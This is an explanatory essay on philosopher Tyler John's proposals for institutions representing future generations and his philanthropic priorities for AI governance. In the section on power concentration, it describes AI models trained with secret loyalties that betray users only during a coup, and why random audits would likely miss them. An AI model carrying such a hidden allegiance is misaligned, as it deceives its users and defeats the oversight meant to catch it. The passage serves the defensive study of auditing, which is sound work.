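# Tyler John on longtermist institutions and priorities for AI governance

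## Tyler John's work and their account of why governments neglect the future

Tyler John is a philosopher and an adviser to philanthropists. In early political work, John asked how to redesign governments to serve people not yet born. More recently, John has worked on which AI safety and AI governance projects donors should fund. The political work is based on an explanation John developed with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill for why governments give so little weight to anything beyond the next few years.

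### Career

John worked on medical and animal ethics before turning to future generations. The online philosophy archive PhilArchive lists a 2017 article on allocating scarce health care without discriminating against disabled people, and a 2018 book on chimpanzee rights by John and twelve other philosophers. John also held a bioethics fellowship at the US National Institutes of Health before starting a philosophy doctorate at Rutgers University.

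John had begun turning to political institutions by March 2020, when they gave the talk *Representing future generations* (2020) at an online conference of effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. John was then a Global Priorities Fellow at the Forethought Foundation, which paid for the research. They completed a doctorate in 2022 with a dissertation in political philosophy and institutional design. In *Chronopolitanism* (2022), John argues that states owe duties of legitimacy to future citizens as well as present ones, proposes institutions to lengthen governments' time horizons, and asks whether changing people's attitudes to animals now could improve the far future.

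By 2021 John had also joined Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors free of charge. Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a book of essays John edited with Longview's founder, Natalie Cargill, lists John as head of research. John then led Longview's grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, particularly AI, according to Longview Philanthropy's staff profile *Dr Tyler John*. After leaving Longview, John requested funding for up to six months of independent advice to several philanthropists, mainly on US AI policy. In that request, John put the total at $60 million in grants over four years, all for work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects.

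John now works at the Effective Institutions Project, a philanthropic advisory and research organisation. John is its Senior AI Program Officer and manages the Foundation Layer Fund, according to the organisation's donation page, *The Foundation Layer Fund*. The organisation said in a September 2025 job advertisement that it was founded in 2021. Its chief executive is Ian David Moss, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Ian David Moss*.

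### Longtermism, AGI and alignment

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, because future people matter equally and may vastly outnumber us. John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, start with the number of future people. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and the Sun will not make the Earth uninhabitable for hundreds of millions. On those timescales, future people outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. The second premise is that a person's distance from us in time matters no more morally than their distance in space. The third is that people alive now can do something that reliably makes the far future better. John stated this premise as a conditional in the 2020 talk, and it has to be one, because large numbers of future people give us no reason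 to do anything in particular if we cannot affect how their lives go.

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with future generations, including distant ones. In the dissertation, John reserves "strong longtermism" for the stronger claim that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are the main thing that makes them good or bad, and gives 1,000 years from now as an example of "long-term".

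The complaint about governments doesn't depend on either version. John and MacAskill report that elected officials usually work on horizons of two to five years, and that official estimates of a law's cost typically cover between a few years and a decade. Someone who cared about nothing beyond their grandchildren's lifetimes could object to that. But a government that learned to plan thirty years ahead would fix most of the shortcomings the chapter cites and still fall far short of the horizon longtermism calls for.

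John and MacAskill focus on governments partly because of their size, with combined spending of over $25 trillion a year by the chapter's figure. They also regard governments as the best means of solving large coordination problems. They add that laws change what people consider morally acceptable, so a reform might outlast the particular policies it produces.

John's later work relies on two more terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do everything humans can do. John sees a "meaningful chance" of AGI within a few years, according to the overview of John's guide for donors, reproduced on Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer* page. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue its intended instructions or values. These are different targets, because a system could follow all its owner's instructions without serving anyone else's values. John's fund supports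 research to make AI reliably follow instructions, whereas John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, discusses aligning AGI to values.

### Missing information, and two kinds of discounting

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to give too little weight to effects beyond the next few years. In a later chapter, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John gives a rough estimate that it costs hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars a year and leads to many millions of deaths from disasters and badly directed spending.

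John and MacAskill sort the causes into three groups, following earlier work by the political theorists Simon Caney, Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries. Epistemic causes are gaps and errors in what officials know, which could stop them from doing right by the future even if they wanted to. Motivational causes are the reasons officials might neglect the future even if they knew all they needed to. Institutional causes are whatever would still prevent officials from acting if they had both the knowledge and the will.

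The epistemic causes start with ordinary uncertainty. A government that pays today for a benefit fifty years off cannot be sure that the policy will work, what the world will be like by then, what people will want, or whether later governments will stick to the plan. Each doubt lowers the probability *p* that a benefit of size *B* ever arrives, and so lowers its expected value, *p* × *B*. John and MacAskill call this discounting rational. They still want less of it, because *p* depends partly on how much anyone has troubled to find out. (A footnote concedes that expected value may not be the right model for decisions about the very long term.)

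Pure time preference is different, and the chapter classifies it under motivation. It means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later, however certain it is. To see the difference, consider a hypothetical flood barrier that would save 1,000 lives fifty years from now, if it works.

- One planner gives the barrier a one-in-five chance of working and has no pure time preference. This planner counts 200 lives.
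- Another planner is sure the barrier will work, but marks lives down by 3 per cent for every year of delay. This planner counts about 228.

Both planners start with a figure of 228, the first because the barrier might fail and the second because the flood is far off. When new engineering studies establish that the barrier will hold, the first planner's figure rises to 1,000, while the second's stays at 228. Better forecasting can therefore correct the first kind of discounting but not the second, which is called pure time preference. Over long periods, pure time preference gives absurd results. At 3 per cent a year, one life today outweighs about 2.6 million lives in 500 years' time. John and MacAskill want official assessments of new laws to set the rate of pure time preference at zero, while still allowing for uncertainty.

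Some discounting of the future that stems from ignorance is irrational. People respond more strongly to a vivid danger than to an abstract trend, and they overestimate their ability to control risks they do not understand. They also judge by the recent past because it is easier to see. Voters can observe how the economy did last year but know little about how it will do in ten years, so they save effort by rewarding whatever seemed to work recently.

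In the chapter, John and MacAskill use Covid-19 as their example. They suggest that decision-makers may have assumed the new coronavirus posed risks like those of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, instead of forecasting from the properties of the virus itself, such as how many people each patient infected and what share of patients died. They present this only as a possibility and cite no evidence that any particular government reasoned this way, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish that it operated.

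### Impatience and partiality

John and MacAskill find broad agreement in the research that political actors have a pure time preference and that it is a significant source of short-termism. They find little agreement on how strong it is, what shape it takes or whether anything can change it. In the talk, John described the literature as "all over the place". This disagreement makes it hard to say how much short-termism pure time preference explains.

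It takes less research to believe that partiality plays a role. People only ever meet their contemporaries, so an official who favours family, friends or community favours contemporaries, even without being impatient or mistaken about the facts. Partiality would explain part of the short-termism on climate change, which is John's usual example. The cost of cutting emissions falls on people a minister knows and answers to, while many of those who would gain are people the minister will never meet. John adds a related bias towards identified lives over statistical ones, which leads people to give a named patient help that they would not give to an unknown number of future patients.

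A critic could object that governments exist to serve their own citizens, so a minister who puts living constituents first is doing the job. John and MacAskill write that motivational causes lead people to discount the future "wrongfully", but they do not defend that judgment in their diagnosis. John's dissertation does, arguing that the most promising theories of what makes a state legitimate imply duties to future generations as well as to present citizens. This would mean that the minister has misunderstood who the constituents are. If John is wrong, though, part of what the chapter calls short-termism is democracy working as intended.

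The chapter also lists self-interest as a cause. If people discounted the future mainly because they would not live to see it, the young should support long-term policies more than the old do. But in the 2023 chapter *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John reports that researchers have found no relationship between age and willingness to support such policies. This finding weakens the case for a popular remedy, giving younger voters more political power, though self-interest might still matter over longer spans, since a twenty-year-old will not see the year 2200 either.

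### Elections, budget windows and broken promises

Scholars discuss elections more than any other institutional cause of short-termism. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they favour benefits that voters will notice before the next election and can credit to them, and they hide or postpone the costs. This explanation is plausible but less secure than its popularity suggests. John and MacAskill cite a dissenting 1982 study by Nathaniel Beck on whether a political business cycle exists. If elections were the main cause, longer terms of office should reduce short-termism, but in 2020 John knew of only a few studies of longer election cycles and very little on whether they have this effect.

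Budget rules do similar harm in a simpler way. When the official estimate of a law's cost covers ten years, it leaves out costs that arrive in year eleven. A legislator who knows exactly what an expensive law will cost can still make it look cheap by delaying the spending. Performance targets with short deadlines have the same effect on civil servants. John and MacAskill also blame the 24-hour news cycle, party polarisation and omnibus bills, which are huge packages of legislation that pass or fail long before anyone can discuss them in full.

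A government can commit to a policy for thirty years, but it cannot stop its successor from cancelling it. Even voters who care a great deal about 2050 may refuse to pay a tax now for a benefit then, because they reasonably suspect that some later government will spend the money on something else. Bodies created to protect the future have faced the same problem. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill take the two cases as a sign that institutions with a veto or comparable power are, for now, too partisan to survive a change of government.

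### Why one reform is not enough

John and MacAskill conclude that a variety of causes calls for a variety of reforms. The thought experiment they use to sort the causes supports this, since impatience and elections would remain even if officials had the knowledge they lack. A stronger reason is that the causes reinforce one another. Voters who judge by the recent past are an epistemic problem, but they also give politicians a reason to pursue quick, visible results. Broken promises are an institutional problem, but the chapter also lists the insecurity of political commitments among the reasons why discounting the future is rational. For example, a perfect forecast of the climate in 2080 would not reassure a voter who doubts that the next parliament will keep today's commitments.

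The boundaries between the groups are therefore loose, and other scholars draw them differently. In CUSP's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney, whose typology the chapter adapts, traces short-termism to four factors.

The chapter doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes. Even if there are many causes, one could account for most of the neglect, in which case a single well-aimed reform might achieve most of what is achievable. The causes also don't each need a separate remedy. John and MacAskill argue that one of their four proposals, a research institute inside government, would act on ignorance, bias, weak motivation and electoral pressure all at once. In a survey for the 2020 talk, John found about 40 proposed mechanisms for making states less short-termist, but judged that not many of them were very good.

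## Four institutions proposed to represent future generations

In November 2019, John posted *Institutions for Future Generations* on a forum for effective altruists and asked readers to add to it. The post listed 33 institutions and policies, from longer election cycles to a fourth branch of government. John planned to judge each by how much good it could do in the very long run, how politically feasible it was, how easily other interests could take it over, and how well it could serve as a symbol for a wider movement. Few of the ideas were original to John, who expected many to prove unpromising.

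Readers persuaded John to add a criterion for strength of evidence and to broaden "political feasibility" to ease of implementation in general. One reader asked about permanence, and John replied that many recent bodies of this kind had not survived even one election cycle and that permanence might deserve its own category. The promised report never appeared. In *Follow up on institutions for future generations*, posted in April 2023, John shared the rough notes, wrote that the research had ended in 2020, and did not expect to return to the project.

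The most developed published proposals are the four reforms in the 2021 chapter with MacAskill. Three of them appeared in some form on the 2019 list, but the futures assembly did not, though a reader suggested citizens' assemblies in reply to that list.

To see how the four institutions would work, suppose a government proposes a bill to bury toxic waste in cheap lined pits, which would save it £50 million a year. The liners last about 60 years, after which there is an even chance that the pits leak and the state has to spend £20 billion cleaning up. A ten-year costing shows a saving of £500 million. Over 60 years, ignoring interest and inflation, the bill saves £3 billion but has an expected clean-up cost of £10 billion.

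### Research institutes inside government

The first reform is a public research body that reports on long-term trends, the likely effects of policies, and important matters that the electoral cycle pushes aside. John and MacAskill want it to set its own agenda, and suggest that professional associations choose the researchers so that politicians cannot. It could not block anything, and at most could require the legislature to read its reports and respond. In the 2020 talk, John also proposed that it keep an archive of who supported which policies and what happened afterwards.

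The institute is mainly meant to reduce ignorance. John thinks governments already have more expertise than they can absorb and don't know whom to trust, so they need a small, nonpartisan body to assess and summarize it for them. With the waste bill, the institute would be the most likely of the four to find out how long the liners last. But ministers could believe its report and still pass the bill, because the pits will not leak until long after they have left office.

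The best-documented precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey for the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports "useful" to "very useful". John and MacAskill also cite an analysis that found its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. This is good evidence that legislators' staff will use such a body, but weaker evidence that it made Congress look further ahead, which the survey figure doesn't measure. Congress abolished the office, but a bill to bring it back was before the House of Representatives when John gave the talk in March 2020.

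In *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries that a research institute could be influential and wrong. He writes that experts in the 1970s commonly believed oil production would peak by the 1990s, and that a long-term research institute would have told the government to stockpile foreign oil, leaving the poorest people unable to afford heating and transport. The risk is real, but the example is odd, because the United States had such an institute at the time, the Office of Technology Assessment. The savings that John and MacAskill cite came from that office's studies of a substitute for oil.

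### Futures assemblies

A futures assembly is a permanent body of randomly chosen citizens who advise government on behalf of future generations. John and MacAskill suggest 50 to 250 members, serving full-time for about two years on roughly a national legislator's salary. Members would choose their own topics and summon experts, and their advice would not be binding.

The assembly is meant to address institutional causes of short-termism. Its members don't face elections, depend on donors or answer to a party. On the waste bill, they could question engineers for a month and then recommend stronger pits or a clean-up fund. If the government rejected their recommendations, the only penalty would be damage to its reputation. John and MacAskill expect that damage to be serious, since the members are a fair sample of the public. But after two years of listening to experts, the members would no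 longer think quite as the public does, and a minister could point that out.

Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, is John and MacAskill's main example. Its deliberations led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion and substantially shaped the country's Climate Action Plan, so ordinary citizens chosen by lot can evidently influence a government on difficult subjects. However, the assembly had a list of topics to consider and no mandate to speak for future people. In *Looking to the future*, Harris (2021) asks whether the future was "in the room" during its work on climate change. One critic counts Ireland as evidence against the proposal, because the assembly recommended removing a constitutional protection for the unborn. That argument works only if a foetus belongs to the future generations John has in mind. The same critic makes a better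 point, that the assembly could hear from the people the law affected, which is impossible when those people don't exist yet.

John has conceded that the design has no strong way to make members care more about future generations. It relies on the concern they already have and removes obstacles to acting on it. There is some evidence that a mandate helps, though it comes from parents voting for their own living children. In a Japanese survey John cites, a sizable minority of parents chose a different party from their usual one when asked to cast a vote on their children's behalf.

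### Posterity impact assessments

A posterity impact assessment is a required public report on the long-run effects of a proposed law, modelled on environmental impact assessments. Whoever proposes the law must produce the report, so no new body is needed. John and MacAskill would require one for all legislation with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They want the assessment to have no cut-off date and not to discount effects merely because they occur later. The requirement addresses ignorance by making the sponsor research these effects, and weak motivation by making harmful bills embarrassing to propose.

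Their precedent is the Well-being of Future Generations Bill, which Lord John Bird introduced in the UK House of Lords. The 2020 version required public bodies to assess how any change in spending or policy would affect future generations "at least 25" years ahead, or explain why they had not. In the talk, John praised the bill but criticised the 25-year limit, because politicians can delay costs until after any fixed period. The waste bill's sponsor, for example, could stop the assessment at year 25 and truthfully report a saving of £1.25 billion and no leaks.

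John and MacAskill also consider penalties stronger than embarrassment, such as making legislators pay an insurance premium against a bill's expected damage, net of its expected benefits. For the waste bill, the net expected damage is £7 billion. No legislator could insure that personally, so the premium would have to come out of a public budget and would affect a minister much less.

Obstruction is the more serious danger. Opponents have often used environmental assessments to delay building projects on spurious grounds, and John calls this the trickiest objection to the proposal. Posterity assessments could be worse, because nobody can check a forecast for 60 years ahead in time to expose a dishonest one. Patel would give enforcement to one identifiable agency instead of the courts, and the government could dismiss the agency's head for unreasonable rulings. John has suggested something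 similar, with an independent research institute writing the assessments, but remains unsure what would work.

### An upper house, and pensions that depend on the future

Of the four reforms, only the last could stop the waste bill's supporters from passing it. John and MacAskill imagine a legislature with a lower house that represents the interests of people alive today and an upper house that represents those of everyone who comes later. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. A lottery among eligible voters would fill the upper house, perhaps with some seats for randomly chosen experts. A constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people against both houses.

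The members would agree measurable long-term targets with an independent research body and work towards them. Decades later, the state would set their pensions according to how well things had turned out. This is meant to give members the motivation that the assembly lacks. It also requires an age limit, since members who died before receiving the pension bonus would not benefit from it.

A single review would not catch the waste bill. If auditors looked at the pits after 30 years they would find them dry, and would pay the members who had approved them. John and MacAskill therefore suggest that each house could set the pensions of an earlier one, knowing that a later house will judge how fairly it did so. John develops the idea in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. Suppose the gap is 30 years:

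- The house of year 60 has to deal with the leak. It cuts the pensions of the year-30 house for having rewarded the people who allowed it.
- The year-30 house sees this coming, so it refuses to reward today's members.
- Today's members see that coming too, and vote against the bill.

The chain works only if the year-30 house can tell that dry pits are going to leak, so it depends on the research institute. It also depends on how members value money. In an appendix to John's paper, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves that such a chain can hold if γ < 1 − δ. Here γ is how much a member values giving a predecessor one pound, as a fraction of how much they value a pound of their own. δ is how much they discount their own future bonus for impatience, the risk of dying first and the risk that someone scraps the scheme. If a member values a pound in 30 years' time at 40p today, δ is 0.6, and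 the member must value giving a predecessor a pound at less than 40p. Otherwise the pleasure of giving outweighs the threat of losing a bonus, and the bonuses would have to grow with every generation for the threat to remain effective.

Siegmann's proof shows that cooperation is possible, but John accepts that it doesn't show cooperation will happen. Successive corrupt houses could agree to reward one another whatever they did, and that arrangement would also be stable. John expects cooperation rather than corruption because members tend to follow their office's mandate, cooperation is the only arrangement anyone will have explained to them, and voters would shut down an openly corrupt scheme. None of this has been tried. In the 2020 talk, John also mentioned evidence that public servants respond more to the work itself than to pay, and a colleague's concern that they want a secure income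 in old age.

Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, argues that representation of future generations will probably remain inadequate because future people cannot hold their representatives to account as contemporaries can. John's chain is an ingenious substitute for this accountability, but the judges at every link are people living at that time, with their own interests. John estimates that the chain might extend politicians' horizons to between a hundred and a thousand years, and thinks it very unlikely to extend them to a million.

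In this later paper, John attaches the pensions to an advisory futures assembly instead of a house with a veto. The assembly would now have 100 to 600 members serving three to five years. This change separates the pensions, the most original part of the upper house, from the veto, the part most likely to provoke repeal.

### Giving more power to the young

A simpler way to lengthen political horizons would be to give more power to people who will live to see the results. In 2019, MacAskill proposed weighting votes by age. Based on experiments, referendums and a survey, John doubts that younger voters would choose differently.

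Psychologists measure impatience by offering people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. Of the studies John cites, five found that people become more impatient with age, six found they become less impatient, and three found no relationship. Many of these experiments involved delays of under a year, too short for life expectancy to matter much. The three that covered periods of at least ten years also had conflicting results.

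Evidence from voting is more relevant. A study of 305 Swiss referendums found that older and younger people vote for their own generation's interests, but many of the questions concerned short-term interests, such as a young worker's interest in better unemployment benefit, or school spending. On the environment, the same study found that a 20-year-old was about 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the greener option. This effect is small for a 60-year age gap, but it makes John's summary that researchers have found "no empirical relationship" slightly too strong.

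The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran the most direct test. They asked 1,213 Americans about a hypothetical pension reform that would impose taxes and benefit cuts for 5 or 40 years to prevent much larger ones later. Age made no discernible difference. People were put off because they doubted that the policy would work and that later politicians would keep the bargain, and a younger electorate would not remove those doubts.

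John does see one advantage in young members, because a 30-year-old can expect to collect a bonus at 60. John therefore proposes a futures assembly of people under about 40 and applies the pension chain to it. This argument relies only on young people having more years left to live. John adds, more speculatively, that deliberating together might give members a shared identity as young people and make them more willing to defend the long-term interests of their age group.

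### Why modest reforms come first

John and MacAskill recommend the first three reforms now and leave the upper house for the coming decades or centuries. They argue that governments could adopt the three soon and that the next government would have less reason to abolish them. As evidence, they cite the fate of the commissioners in Israel and Hungary, which they blame on those bodies' strong powers.

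Two cases are little evidence for a general rule, and the Office of Technology Assessment complicates it. The office had no formal power and lasted 23 years, much longer than either commissioner, but Congress still abolished it. A lack of power may help an institution survive, but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also makes survival less impressive, since a government has little reason to abolish something it can ignore.

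John's other reason is that laws influence attitudes, so a modest body for future generations might create the support that a stronger one needs. In the talk, John said that moderate reforms will be too weak in the long run, and that small jurisdictions should try riskier ones so that others can see what happens. If the effect on attitudes is small, the case for modest reforms will rest on their direct effects, which for the waste bill may be no more than a well-publicised warning.

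### Objections to special bodies

Some critics doubt that future people need institutions of their own. A government depends on its citizens believing that it cares about them, and a body that represents other people could damage that belief. This objection has little force against a research institute but is much stronger against an upper house, which could block help for people who are struggling now in the name of future people who can't confirm that they want the money saved. There is some evidence of public goodwill from the Institute for Futures Studies' *Survey on Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (2024), which covered six countries. The popular options included expert councils, seats for the young in parliament and a power to sue governments for neglecting future generations. But people who like the idea of such a body may not trust it after it has overruled their own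 representatives.

Political parties would also have a reason to try to control a powerful body. One reader of the 2019 post pointed out that parties can defend almost any programme as serving future generations. One party could propose to stop using natural resources for the sake of those generations, while another could propose to use them as fast as possible to make those generations rich. Random selection keeps party loyalists from seeking the seats, but it doesn't settle which programme would benefit future generations.

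Other critics say that John and MacAskill are wrong to start with an ideal, that future people should count equally, and design institutions to fit it. The alternative is to study how existing institutions work in practice and ask which of them already produce good long-term policy. When a reader raised a version of this objection in 2019, John answered that the survey considered existing institutions only where they were variants of its proposals, and agreed that it would be useful to know which ones to preserve and what had made them work. Constitutional law offers many examples to study. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, many constitutions now recognise a right to a healthy environment or oblige the state to preserve natural resources for future generations, and some of these provisions are legally enforceable. In a country with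 such a provision, opponents of the waste bill could challenge it in an existing court.

John has replied more fully to a related argument that special institutions are unnecessary if voters care about the future and will never win their support if they don't. By that reasoning, John says, there would have been no point in giving women the vote or outlawing discrimination. The comparison shows that a society can bind itself to act better than it usually does. But women could march, strike and, once they had the vote, punish politicians who tried to take it back. Future generations can do nothing if a government abolishes a body meant to protect them.

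## Which AI interventions John puts first

In *The Foundation Layer: Philanthropic strategy for the AGI transition* (2026), a guide for donors, John argues that AGI may be only years away and could go badly in three ways. People could lose control of AI systems, many more people could get access to new weapons, and whoever controls the most advanced AI could gain lasting power over everyone else. John thinks existing institutions are too weak to cope, and that donors can start funding solutions early.

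The case for hurrying depends mostly on AGI arriving soon. Someone who expects it in 2060 could share all of John's worries and still prefer to spend slowly.

The Effective Institutions Project's Foundation Layer Fund, which John manages, makes grants in the five areas that the guide describes:

- alignment science, so that AI reliably follows instructions
- technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to verify compliance with treaties
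- technology to defend against AI-enabled pandemics
- ways to avoid the concentration of power
- talent and infrastructure for the other four

Verification tools would be useful for many possible treaties, so paying for them doesn't commit John to any particular one.

Alignment science is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It does nothing to prevent misuse, because a perfectly obedient system would serve a terrorist or a would-be dictator as well as anyone else. Success in alignment would therefore make the other areas more important.

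### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to those who would misuse them. A capability spreads when someone steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or when another developer trains a model that can do the same things.

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for research on AI chips that help enforce rules about their own use. The request shows how such technology works, but it came from John's former employer, so it doesn't show which mechanisms John prefers.

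One device Longview wanted would limit how fast data can leave the machine that stores the weights. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly six days to copy them, which gives the owner time to notice. A written answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a single user would hardly notice the limit. But a server that answers thousands of people at once needs a higher limit, which lets a thief copy the weights faster.

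Stopping other developers from catching up is harder. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours that if a developer of open models, which anyone can download, stayed four months behind the leading American companies, every terrorist and rogue state would get each dangerous capability four months after those companies did. Better algorithms, leaked models and cheaper computing power are also increasing the number of institutions that matter, according to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*.

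So nonproliferation mostly gives people time, and its value depends on how they use it. Four months may be enough to fix a software flaw but not to equip a country for a pandemic.

### Checking that rivals keep an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the number of chips used to train any one model. Each would want proof that the other was complying. Advanced chips are scarce physical objects, which makes them harder to hide than code or weights, so inspectors could start by locating them.

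Longview's preferred method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make a chip in Beijing seem to be in Singapore.

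This works only if the right chip responds. The chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and an owner who extracted the key could put it in a decoy near the server. A prototype existed in 2025, but Longview still wanted researchers to test it against key theft and deliberate delays.

Location alone would help to enforce export controls, but a limit on training also requires evidence of what the chips are doing. Longview described several ways to get it:

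- Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data very quickly. A chip that can make fast connections only to a fixed set of others can't join a larger cluster in secret.
- Sensors can measure power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions, and use them to estimate how much work the chips are doing and whether it is training.
- Chips can keep secure logs of their work. Cryptographic proofs based on these logs could show an inspector how much computing a company did without revealing its code.

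These methods detect violations, but a licensing system could also punish them. Each chip would slow down after a set number of operations unless it received a new signed licence, and the authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip in the wrong country. However, whoever issued the licences could also slow down a rival's entire AI industry, so a system meant to prevent one danger on John's list could add to another, the concentration of power. It is hard to imagine either country letting the other issue the licences.

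The people holding the chips would have reasons to tamper with them. Longview concedes that nothing is likely to stop a state that breaks the rules openly. It hopes to deter those who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Let *q* be the probability of detection, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss from being caught. Cheating is worthwhile in expectation if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*. If the loss is three times the gain, a detection rate above 25 per cent is enough to deter. But if a government thinks winning a race to AGI is worth nine times what it would lose by getting caught, the rate has to be above 90 per cent.

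This complicates John's argument, because the more power AGI would give its owner, the harder it is to deter cheating. Verification makes an agreement enforceable only if somebody is prepared to punish violations. Better chips can raise *q*, but only governments can raise *L*, by agreeing in advance on serious consequences.

Even if no one tampers with a chip, a country might have chips it never declared, which is one reason to combine these mechanisms with inspections and cameras, as Longview suggests. Governments may also fear that the other side has hidden a backdoor in the hardware. Unofficial diplomacy could ease such fears, and in 2024 Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave $50,000 to the Pacific Forum for talks between American and Chinese experts.

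### Defending against pandemics

John's fund also supports defensive technology, because dangerous biological knowledge may spread whatever governments agree to. Better masks and air filters, for example, protect people from a pathogen whether or not anyone controlled the AI that helped design it. They also work against natural diseases, so this area depends less than the others on John's forecasts about AGI.

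John has wanted to fund biosecurity for some time, and after leaving Longview he hoped to bring about the largest biosecurity prize ever. With a prize, donors don't have to guess who will succeed, though researchers must find money elsewhere until they win. Austin Chen, who approved John's funding request, thought there were too few prizes for great work.

Biosecurity may also suit donors who want measurable results. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted as tylermjohn, John proposed a platform for small donors to fund work on existential risk. Projects would need to be able to spend at least $10 million a year and to quantify how much each extra dollar reduces the risk. John guessed that some biosecurity projects would qualify.

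### Preventing the concentration of power

Concentration of power here means a small group gaining lasting control over others by controlling advanced AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all of their jobs, their refusal would do little to limit a dictator's power.

John's fund lists four remedies: audits of AI models, AI tools that help people coordinate, human supervision of the most capable systems, and mechanism design for the economy. Mechanism design means writing the rules of a market or a vote so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. Coordination tools could help thousands of people reach a compromise they would never have time to negotiate themselves. As responses to a coup, both are much vaguer than audits.

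According to the guide, seven companies account for 24 per cent of global GDP. This figure probably compares the companies' stock market value with the world's annual output. Market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can't be a share of one year's output. The danger John describes doesn't depend on this figure.

Auditors could check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, whether its safeguards work, and whether its developer follows its own safety rules. But to prevent a seizure of power, they would also need to look for secret loyalties, one of the topics in Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026). A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve their interests while it appears to serve its users.

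Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Suppose that a model used throughout a government betrays its users in one conversation out of every ten million, because it acts on its loyalty only when a coup is under way. An auditor who tests 100,000 random conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a betrayal. Auditors would have a better chance if they could inspect the training data and the records of who changed the model. They would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined.

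Governments have begun to require or encourage audits. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

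Together these measures partly provide the auditing that John's fund supports. But the White House commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The Illinois audits are compulsory but could begin too late if AGI comes as soon as John fears. An auditor who checks only that a company has followed its published safety procedures could also approve a model with a secret loyalty.

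### Training people and building state capacity

A government also needs people who can understand an audit. They are part of its state capacity, which is the expertise, staff and information it needs to understand a problem and act on it. Suppose a company tells a ministry that auditors found its model could not help anyone make a pathogen. An official without technical training might not know to ask whether the auditors tested the model with its safeguards removed, even though a thief could remove them.

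Fellowships can supply such people fairly quickly. A donor pays for a specialist to spend a year or two in a government office that couldn't otherwise recruit one. The office gets help immediately, and some fellows stay on or return later in more senior jobs. In 2024, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government. Unlike fellowships, which bring in one expert at a time, the research institute John proposed in the earlier work would be a permanent source of expertise.

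According to Founders Pledge, John's employer also tries to improve institutions directly by commissioning reports on how particular bodies, such as the US National Security Council, could respond better to AI. A report can identify a missing team or a slow procedure, but officials still have to act on the findings.

John's comments as a grantmaker are a reason for caution about training programmes. Posting as tylermjohn, John wrote that effective altruist organisations had more junior applicants than they could use, partly because they lacked managers. John advised applicants to build their skills elsewhere, under excellent managers. John has also found fellowships puzzling to evaluate. If the field lacks experienced people, a programme that only attracts more beginners won't help much.

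Fellowships also face political difficulties. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Government offices may now be less willing to take fellows whose salaries come from donors associated with the movement.

John once suggested that many small donors fund a computing cluster for safety research, but admitted that its benefits would be hard to estimate without good reporting on the research it made possible.

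### Whether donors are still needed

The argument for philanthropy is strongest when few others are paying, and AI companies are now creating large sums for charity. In May 2026, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public* (Bailey, 2026) estimates that those shares would be worth about $100 billion at the valuation Anthropic is reportedly seeking.

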